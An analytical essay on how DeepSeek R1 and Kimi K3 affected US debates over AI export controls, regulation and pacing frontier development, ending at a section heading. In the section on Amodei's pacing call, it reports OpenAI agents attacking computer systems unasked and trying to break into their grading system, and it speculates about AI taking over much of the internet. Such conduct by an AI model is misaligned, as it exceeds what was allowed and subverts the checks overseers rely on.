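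DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. R1 did about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on mathematics and science tests, at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

On 23 January, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025) presented R1 as confirmation that open models would matter in the competition with China. Three days later, before the market fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of Trump, posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025).

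Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on Monday 27 January. This was the largest one-day loss of value for any US company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. US stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion.

The losses were concentrated in companies that make or supply chips. An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1 per cent, while the S&P 500 fell only 1.5 per cent. Taboga reads this as investors revising their view of how much computing power AI would need, since AI companies would buy fewer chips if a good model cost so little to train and run. He does not claim that R1 caused the whole fall, which came during earnings season. If investors had concluded that China was beating America at AI, they should also have sold Meta, which builds its own models, but its shares rose 1.9 per cent. Alphabet and Microsoft did fall, so the pattern has exceptions.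 But investors seem to have worried mainly about Nvidia's future sales, although many politicians thought the worry was about China.

The fear about sales soon looked mistaken. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares traded above $143 on 18 February, higher than just before the fall, and that big technology companies had not cut their spending plans. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that investors had misread R1 (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can increase its total consumption.

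R1 took little business from American laboratories in its first year. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. Closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 64 per cent of that traffic in the week of R1's release and 62 per cent a year later, when the total had grown fourteenfold. Their share had fallen to 23 per cent by late July 2026, just after the release of Kimi K3. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who buys AI, but if R1 had been ruining American companies, the damage would probably have appeared there sooner.

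### How attention spread on Bluesky

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* examines the week between R1's release and the public reaction. The researchers identified communities on the social network through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to one another. They sorted these communities into six groups defined by their interest in AI, such as AI researchers and anti-AI activists, and eleven defined by academic discipline. For each group, they collected posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek" from 1 January to 1 March 2025.

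They then fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology. A user starts as susceptible, becomes "infected" on posting about DeepSeek, and "recovers" after a day without another such post. People can pick up the topic from accounts they follow or directly from outside, for example from the news. To measure the first route, the researchers calculated a reproduction number:

reproduction number = (β / γ) × λ

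Here β is the rate at which the topic passes along each link between users, γ is the rate at which users drop it, and λ measures how strongly the group's network amplifies it. Above 1, discussion can grow by itself, while below 1 it dies out unless outside news sustains it.

Mentions of DeepSeek rose slightly soon after 20 January in the four groups closest to the technology (AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering). In the other groups they stayed mostly flat until 27 January. Nearly all the groups with enough data then peaked within about a day and a half. The news on 27 January drew economists into the discussion at about 342 times their normal rate, compared with 19 times for AI researchers, some of whom were already discussing R1. Reproduction numbers in these groups ranged from 0.7 to 1.8, so users in most groups passed the topic on, though seldom strongly. Most people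 still posted nothing about it; the share who did was 21 per cent in the general AI group, 5 per cent among economists and 4 per cent among political scientists. Mentions soon fell to a low level, with no comparable revival by August 2026.

The timing is the most reliable of these findings because it is visible in the raw counts. The split between outside news and spread among users is less reliable. The researchers dated the event to 27 January, so their model counts any direct reaction to the release a week earlier as spread among users. The model also overstated the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of 2.4, and its estimates come without margins of error. Starter packs favour prominent accounts, and Bluesky's users are not representative of voters. Daily surveys from that January are better evidence about voters. Still, the delay fits the idea that laypeople respond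 to something they can perceive.

### One event, opposite demands

On 27 January Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also called its efficiency good "because you don't have to spend as much money". The same day, he threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that such tariffs would have made American data centres much more expensive to build.

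Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, compared R1 with Sputnik in a speech published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere," he said. He wanted bipartisan legislation and public investment, and noted he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress.

Other members of Congress were less alarmed. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), the Democratic senator Mark Warner wondered whether R1 was as powerful as DeepSeek said. The Republican John Cornyn called the open release "good news" if the technology was real, because American companies could build on it. His colleague Mike Rounds thought the United States was "on the right track". Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed DeepSeek's progress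 on Biden's AI policies.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also used R1 to criticize Biden. He said it showed that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's AI order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer replied that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies. If so, R1 is poor evidence that safety rules make a country fall behind in AI.

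AI companies and their investors also used the news for their own purposes. On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", that is, trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that in March OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) of Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI companies, recalled Sputnik as the start of decades of American dominance in science and engineering.

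Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, testified on 8 April 2025 at a House subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) wrote that R1 was the AI Sputnik moment he had feared. He wanted Congress to override or suspend "almost 1,000" state and local AI proposals, and he rejected "industrial policy gimmicks" as copying China.

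Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress called the Sputnik comparison "technically misleading". In his view, R1 had surprised Washington because the government employed too few people who could judge a foreign model. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) proposed a dedicated federal team, prizes for open-source AI and a research programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project to work out how AI models reach their answers. He argued that customers and the armed forces would prefer models they could trust. At least one witness therefore used competition with China to argue for more reliability research, which AI safety advocates also want.

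Almost everyone asked for what they already wanted, as Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs would predict. Thierer had raised the prospect of a Chinese "Sputnik moment" in testimony ten months earlier. Many of Fist's recommendations came from a paper his institute had sent to the White House in March. A possible exception appears in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda*, a bulletin from the law firm Mintz. AI companies and chipmakers had complained that export controls stifled innovation, but after R1 some leading AI companies called for tighter controls.

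### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

The most substantive argument R1 set off was over export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for stronger controls, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who agree on little else, urged the commerce secretary to stop chip smuggling and strengthen the "diffusion rule", a measure from late in Biden's presidency that capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

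Opponents replied that the controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepSeek's models as an adaptation to the controls, with leaner designs and software tuned to the weaker chips China could legally buy. Thierer thought the United States could not "bottle up" Chinese AI. Yasir Atalan took a middle position in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He wanted to replace blanket restrictions with narrower, better-enforced ones, and he worried that the diffusion rule would push some 150 countries to develop their own chips or turn to China.

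R1 could not settle the dispute over chip export controls, because of when DeepSeek got its chips. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which it could plausibly have bought legally before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. Dylan Patel, an outside analyst, estimated that DeepSeek had at least 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips in total, and thought half were H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If he was right, DeepSeek succeeded partly because the rule came late and was poorly enforced, so its success is weak evidence of what a tight ban would do.

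There was also some evidence that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder had said before R1 that his problem was "the embargo on high-end chips", never money. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Fortune that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent, and that they might take another year or two to have their full effect. That is a reasonable defence, but the same argument could excuse a failing policy, and nobody could test it in January 2025.

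The advocates of tighter controls won little that lasted. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was then selling to China. It dropped the diffusion rule in May and agreed to let H20 sales resume that summer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to a "repeated loosening" of the controls. This was nearly the opposite of what Moolenaar, Hawley and Warren had asked for, and it suggests that alarm about R1 had little influence on the administration's chip policy by the middle of the year.

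### Cause and coincidence

Because R1 appeared in the first week of a new presidency, many decisions look like responses to it when they were not.

| Decision | Date | Connection with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | First week of Trump's term | None; it came before the alarm |
| Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres | The same week | None; the companies had been planning it since at least March 2024 |
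| Order to draft an AI Action Plan | 23 January 2025 | None; it came before the alarm |
| OpenAI's release of o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Weak; OpenAI had already announced the model |
| Australian ban on DeepSeek in federal systems | February 2025 | Direct |
| House vote to suspend state AI laws for ten years | 22 May 2025 | Indirect; supporters cited the race with China |
| Publication of the AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Possible influence on the contents |

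The repeal of Biden's order matters most for restraint because it removed existing regulation. R1 cannot have been the reason for the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, before R1's release. Sacks cited R1 to justify the repeal only afterwards. Federal agencies had finished most of the order's tasks by January 2025, according to CSET. The main continuing duty that Trump removed was a requirement that developers of very powerful models share training details and safety test results.

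Observers also credited R1 with hurrying American companies. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes o3-mini as OpenAI's response, though OpenAI had said in December, before R1's release, that the model would come out around the end of January. The paper also reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days, which looks more like a reaction to R1.

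It is also unclear how much R1 influenced the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President Vance warned there that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, but Trump's team had favoured light regulation before R1. France announced €109 billion of AI investment at the summit, which President Macron presented as a response to the American Stargate project, not to DeepSeek.

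Some measures do trace back to DeepSeek. Taboga lists the Australian ban and a similar Czech one in July 2025. In Congress, Hawley introduced a bill to ban any trade in AI technology with China, with prison terms for violators. A bipartisan group proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from hostile countries, with some exceptions, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. All these measures restrict Chinese products or trade with China, and none speeds up American research.

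R1's effect on the Action Plan is the hardest to judge. Trump ordered the plan four days before the market fell, so there would have been one without R1. The plan, published in July 2025, encouraged American open-weight models and directed officials to evaluate Chinese ones. R1 probably gave both ideas higher priority, although Vance already supported open-source AI.

The U.S. response to R1 differed most clearly from its response to Sputnik in public research funding. In January 2025 the financial analyst Ed Mills predicted that DeepSeek's success would probably bring more federal investment in AI research. Instead, the National Science Foundation fired 168 workers on 18 February, and Trump was considering cutting its $9 billion budget by up to two-thirds, according to press reports that CSET collected. In the year after Sputnik, Congress had raised the agency's budget by almost $100 million.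 The Trump administration had taken office intending to shrink the federal workforce, and it kept to that plan after R1's release.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

RUSI published the argument that R1 was not a Sputnik moment. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and because the models were open, they could copy the rest and apply it with far more computing power. Fist added that Sputnik was a leap in capability, whereas he put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models. He also pointed out that the Soviets kept their technology secret and built their own satellite, while DeepSeek gave its models away and relied on American chips. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) thought the comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek.

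Fist's estimate of an eight-month gap is open to challenge. He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in mid-2024. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had first shown in September 2024, so the gap in reasoning models was closer to four months. Fist also thought DeepSeek's low costs were close to the industry trend, in which the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. Yet he estimated that V3 cost a tenth as much as comparable American models from eight months earlier, and the trend would cut costs by a factor of only about 2.5 in that time. By his own figures, V3 cost about a quarter of what the trend would predict. Part of that advantage may not be real, since the $5.6 million covers only the final training run and is DeepSeek's own figure.

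Those who defend the Sputnik comparison can also point to the pace of Chinese progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Thierer noted that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Manus released impressive systems within two months of R1. Atalan rejected the label for R1 but added the word "yet", leaving open the possibility that it might apply later.

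A larger weakness in the critics' case is that they ask whether China had overtaken the United States, when a Sputnik moment depends on how people at home react. The alarm after Sputnik also went beyond the facts. The Soviet Union was first into orbit, but the missile gap many Americans came to fear did not exist. Judged by the reaction at home, R1 only just qualifies as a Sputnik moment. It was sudden and public, and leaders of both parties called it a wake-up call. But several senators doubted it, Nvidia's shares recovered in three weeks, and attention faded quickly. Most importantly, the United States began no crash programme in response, though American companies were already spending so heavily on AI that a crash programme might have added little.

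### What R1 could not test

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, no American law or treaty stopped companies from building more capable models, and Congress was not close to passing such a law. Because there was no halt in place, nobody could use R1 to demand that the government abandon one. The episode is therefore not direct evidence of whether a halt would survive.

The R1 episode offers a little more evidence about proposed restraint. In an essay of 7 February that he later attached to his testimony, Thierer used R1 to argue against international AI safety treaties, which he said would "only tie the hands of Western nations". He recalled that the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale. R1 made this argument more vivid because China now looked like it could gain by cheating. But the Trump administration was already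 hostile to such treaties, so there is no sign that they lost an influential supporter because of R1.

The best test of R1's effect on ordinary regulation came in the spring, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, America would lose the AI race to China. The House passed the bill in May, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators had reasons unrelated to AI, such as defending their states' right to legislate, and a stand-alone bill might have fared better. Even so, five months after R1, fear of China was not enough to persuade the Senate to suspend state rules that were far milder than a halt to AI development.

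## Did Chinese progress stop the 2026 push to slow AI?

Chinese progress did not stop the push. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems, and some commentators declared the American lead over. In September the head of Anthropic nevertheless called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies supported him. But by early December Congress had passed no limit on the pace of frontier AI, and opponents of a limit were still arguing that it would let China win.

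These months are the closest test so far of whether AI restraint can withstand a rival's advance. The test is imperfect because every limit at issue was still a proposal and the main ones fell well short of a halt.

### The debate before Kimi K3

Washington was already debating tighter AI rules when K3 appeared. In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", though for years nothing stronger had seemed possible. He thought the evidence had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. Anthropic proposed letting the government block the release of any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Others wanted federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance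 bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Even the Trump administration, which had at first favoured light regulation, had recently moved towards more intervention.

These proposals were ordinary regulation. They would have put conditions on releasing a model without limiting how fast companies improved the next one.

Many people in Washington also believed that America had time. In April CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, trailed the frontier by about eight months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American executives and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of six to twelve months. Zakaria had described the same confidence before R1, and it again left Washington open to surprise.

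### How good was Kimi K3?

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot charged $15 for a million output tokens, almost seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1 but about 40 per cent less than the price of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Moonshot AI claimed less for its model than much of the press did. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the difference. Moonshot published results for eight coding tests, and K3 beat both rivals on two of them. The comparison may still overstate K3's relative performance, because in some tests an older Anthropic model answered the requests that Fable 5 refused.

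The alarm came mainly from K3's ranking on Arena, a service that ranks models through blind comparisons. Within a day of its release, K3 was first in front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Axios wrote that America's commanding lead "is gone". Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, was more cautious, writing that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had "seemingly" cut the lead from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

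A week after the release, the British and American governments' testing institutes published the best independent evidence, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked it to write working attacks. They also asked it to attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure those models' full ability. The first four rows below give scores from Moonshot's announcement, with the best American result beside each. The last two rows come from the government tests.

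| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (coding) | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| HLE-Full (expert-level questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 |
| Attacks that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

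K3 was level with the American models on some tasks and far behind on others. The government tests were narrow and preliminary, and a model's weakness in hacking may not reflect its general ability. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. But the tests show that China had not caught up in every area. The Decoder noted that the results fit an older trend. At the start of 2025 the British institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind, and it had since cut that estimate to four to seven months. On that reading, K3 continued a steady narrowing of the gap that Washington had been slow to notice.

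People also disagreed about how Moonshot had built K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed on 22 July that the company had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder thought K3's poor hacking scores supported the distillation claim. That would make sense if Fable had refused to help with attacks, since a model trained on its answers would then have learned little about them.

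Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disagreed because he thought K3 was too good for distillation to explain, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). His view carries some weight because OpenAI had itself complained of Chinese copying. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, credited much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

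The argument over distillation matters for restraint because slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies if they advance mainly by copying American models. If they can advance without copying, a country that holds back alone will lose its lead sooner.

### Markets and Washington react

Share prices fell on 17 July, the day after the release, but far less than they had after R1. Nvidia lost 2.2 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in January 2025. The Nasdaq fell 1.4 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). An index of chip shares closed 20 per cent below its recent peak. Markets in Asia fell further, by 6.5 per cent in Taipei, 4 per cent in Tokyo and 3 per cent in Shanghai, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026).

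K3 caused only part of this. In *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, Choe (2026) wrote that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors feared that prices were too high and that AI might earn less than promised. Oil was also rising because of the war with Iran, and Netflix had published a disappointing forecast. The fall in Shanghai suggests that investors were not betting on a Chinese victory. As with R1, they seem to have worried more that cheap models would reduce demand for chips.

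The research firm GlobalData found that several prominent people were again speaking of an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and plans for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. In a post quoted in Nusca's *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (2026), he also blamed safety guardrails, calling "woke lobotomized models" the enemy of American competitiveness. TNW reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy and that the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted a congressional investigation.

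Sacks had recommended light regulation for years, and K3 gave him a new argument for it. This time he also had a specific target, the proposal for blocking unsafe models that Anthropic had made only five weeks earlier. His argument had a real basis. American regulators could not stop a Chinese company from releasing its model, so an approval process would delay only the companies they could regulate.

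The administration first responded with denial, the policy of slowing the rival. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and "Entity List restrictions", which would limit what American firms could sell to the targeted Chinese companies. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying" meant to contain China's rise. The state-run Science and Technology Daily also attacked the distillation charge in *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026).

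By late July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models such as K3. Most of Silicon Valley objected, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026). American companies had come to rely on open models because they cost less and gave users more control, so a ban would have hurt some of the firms it was supposed to protect.

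### Why Amodei called for pacing

By September, anyone calling for American laboratories to slow down had to explain why K3 did not rule that out. The call might have seemed easier to make two months earlier. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and both concerned what AI systems themselves were doing.

The first was speed. He wrote that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Chinese companies were benefiting from it too. Moonshot reported that an early version of K3 had done most of the team's work tuning the low-level code that runs on its chips.

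The second reason was an accident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

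Amodei had seen little point in the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research on the latest models could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
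2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because of antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

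Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting" and that training would continue. He wanted talks with China and continued export controls at the same time. He also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, an argument that works only while America has one. Eisenhower's science advisers had made a similar promise about a nuclear test ban.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, supported the call. Their support matters because OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each would lose from slowing down alone. A shared limit might suit companies already at the front, and Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own benefit. But Anthropic proposed pacing even though it had more reason than most to fear Chinese competition, having accused Moonshot of copying its models.

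Chinese commentators read the proposal as containment, and Chinese officials had already described the July threats in the same way. Amodei was asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting China's access to chips, so his plan to slow frontier AI development without giving up the American lead could look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China second.

### A voluntary accord and a channel to Beijing

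Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that slowing down would let China win. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

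The accord gave Amodei part of what he wanted, since it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House had accepted outside checks but not limits on the pace of development, and evaluators who find that a company is moving too fast cannot make it slow down.

In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had given this kind of access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions in METR's reports but could not veto the reports.

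After a summit in September, the administration also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. Only two months earlier, Bessent had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*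 (2026).

None of this limited how capable either country's models could become. Still, the talks weaken the claim that China's progress leaves racing as the only option, because the administration was willing to discuss shared dangers with Beijing four months after K3. It had not shown that it would accept slowing the American industry in return for China slowing its own.

### The proposals at the end of 2026

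In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI never completely took over its own development, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei said Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily.

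He still rejected a halt, writing that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The industry's best-known advocate of slowing down thus used the rivalry with China to argue against a halt, much as Johnson and Trump used it to argue against slowing down at all. He disagreed with them about how much the American lead allows developers to slow down.

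On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal that came closer to a halt. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and a company that never did so would have to stop there. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

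The difficulty is measuring capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions. So although the two leading companies agreed in principle, they still had no limit that anyone could enforce.

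The most detailed response to Chinese models in Congress was a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI, published on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These measures would restrict Chinese models and speed up American development, and none would slow an American laboratory.

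The Senate also heard calls for a pause. Congress had adopted neither a pause nor pacing by early December, although most American adults said in an October AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

### Why the shock did not stop the calls

A rival's advance does not reliably silence advocates of restraint. In September 2026, K3 was recent, Washington was alarmed, and Sacks had already connected the model to safety rules, yet proposals to slow AI became more ambitious afterwards. In June Anthropic had asked for a power to block unsafe releases, and by November Amodei was asking for legal limits on the speed of development.

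One likely explanation is that events at home were alarming too. The OpenAI accident was also sudden and public, but it gave people a reason for caution. The faster progress that worried Amodei was happening in American laboratories as well. In 1957 no similar domestic events competed with Sputnik, and the only visible American failures were failures to keep up with the Soviet Union.

K3 may also have been too weak a shock to severely test the push to slow AI. It did not clearly overtake the leading American models, and within a week government testers had shown that it was well behind in hacking, the ability that worried security officials most. OpenAI and Anthropic were already preparing stronger models. Executives who believed they were still ahead could propose pacing without expecting to lose their lead. Nobody knows whether Altman and Amodei would have made the same proposals if Moonshot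 had been six months ahead.

The company executives who kept calling for restraint were also unusual in that they knew their own unreleased models and did not face elections. The politicians who would have had to vote for a binding rule were more exposed to blame for falling behind, and they did not act.

The timing does not support blaming K3 for the defeat of the binding rules. Trump and Johnson made their case after talk of an AI Sputnik moment had peaked, and they did not need a new Chinese model to make it. Republicans had used the same argument in 2025 for suspending state AI laws. By the autumn of 2026, fear of China was a constant part of the debate that opponents could use against any proposal.

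It is uncertain how much that fear affected the outcome. The administration preferred voluntary agreements for other reasons, and Congress often fails to pass technology laws that have nothing to do with China. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 also showed that the argument can fail. But inaction in that vote protected state rules already in force, while in 2026 it meant there was no federal limit. Opponents of pacing therefore only had to maintain enough doubt to keep Congress from acting, without persuading a majority that China was about to win.

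## Do voters want to race when a rival advances?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most prefer stricter rules for it even when told that China might take the lead as a result. Mentioning China does weaken support for restraint, by 16 percentage points in one survey. But the pollsters mostly asked about regulating AI or slowing it down. None asked whether the country should keep an existing halt after a rival had pulled ahead.

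### The polls of autumn 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026, ten weeks after the release of Kimi K3. It found that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, while most of the rest found the pace about right. Among Democrats 76 per cent chose "too fast", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and must be larger for each party, so it is likely but not certain that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

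AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Just under half said the same about competing with China, a goal that mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the answers don't show which goals they would give up.

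CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (mid-September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most were worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Their preference for slowing development is close to the view of Amodei, who favours pacing and rejects a halt.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents to Politico's September poll saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. Someone could see this possibility and still oppose slowing down, because they might put the chance at one in a hundred or think AI would be more dangerous in Chinese hands.

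### How mentioning China changes the answer

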